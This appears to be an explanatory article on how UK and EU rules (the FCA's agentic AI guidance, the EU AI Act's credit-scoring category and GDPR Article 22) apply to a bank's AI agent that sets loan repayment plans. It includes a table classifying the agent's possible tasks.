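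On 24 November, the FCA added a page specifically on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It sets out the regulator's expectations for financial firms, and also for technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents in financial services. This is a wider audience than the FSB's, which addressed its practices to financial institutions.

That wider audience matters if the borrower also has an agent. Suppose he asks a technology company's app to negotiate with the bank, and the app accepts €150 a month because he forgot to mention his lost shifts. A bank employee can check what the bank's agent did but cannot see what information the app had. The technology company may have no credit staff. A&O Shearman reports that the FCA will review the boundary of its regulatory powers within three to six months of the Mills Review. The FCA's work could help determine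 who is accountable for such an app. Until that is clear, the bank could ask the borrower to confirm his income and the new payment himself before a long plan takes effect.

### When an agent's work counts as credit scoring

The EU AI Act has no separate high-risk category for agents. The repayment agent falls under the credit-scoring category only if its provider intends it to evaluate people's creditworthiness.

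| What the agent does | Does it fall under the credit-scoring category? |
|---|---|
| Sends reminders and explains the standard plans | No |
| Offers the same three-month reduction to anyone who misses a payment | Probably not, because it does not assess the borrower |
| Estimates what each borrower can afford and sets the plan accordingly | Uncertain, but quite possibly |
| Assesses whether a borrower qualifies for a new loan to replace the old one | Yes, for the consumer loans the category covers |
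| Passes its estimate of income to a model that decides on such a loan | Yes, if the estimate materially influences the result |

The lender's agent belongs in the third row. It estimates ability to pay, which is part of the European Commission's draft definition of creditworthiness, but the borrower already has a loan and the category is mainly about access to credit. The lender would be wise to treat the agent as high-risk, because a refused plan can harm a borrower as much as a refused loan, and many of the Act's duties, such as logging and trained reviewers, overlap with what the FSB already recommends. As with any credit-scoring system, having an employee approve every plan or dividing the work among several agents would not change the classification.

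The Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, but data protection law already limits what the agent may do. If it refused a repayment plan by itself and the refusal seriously affected the borrower, the lender would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. Requiring an employee to approve refusals avoids this problem only if the employee considers the case properly and can overrule the agent.

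The agent's legal status can also change after launch. A software update that let it assess borrowers for replacement loans would bring it clearly within the high-risk category. The manager responsible for the agent should therefore have the legal department review any new capability before staff switch it on.
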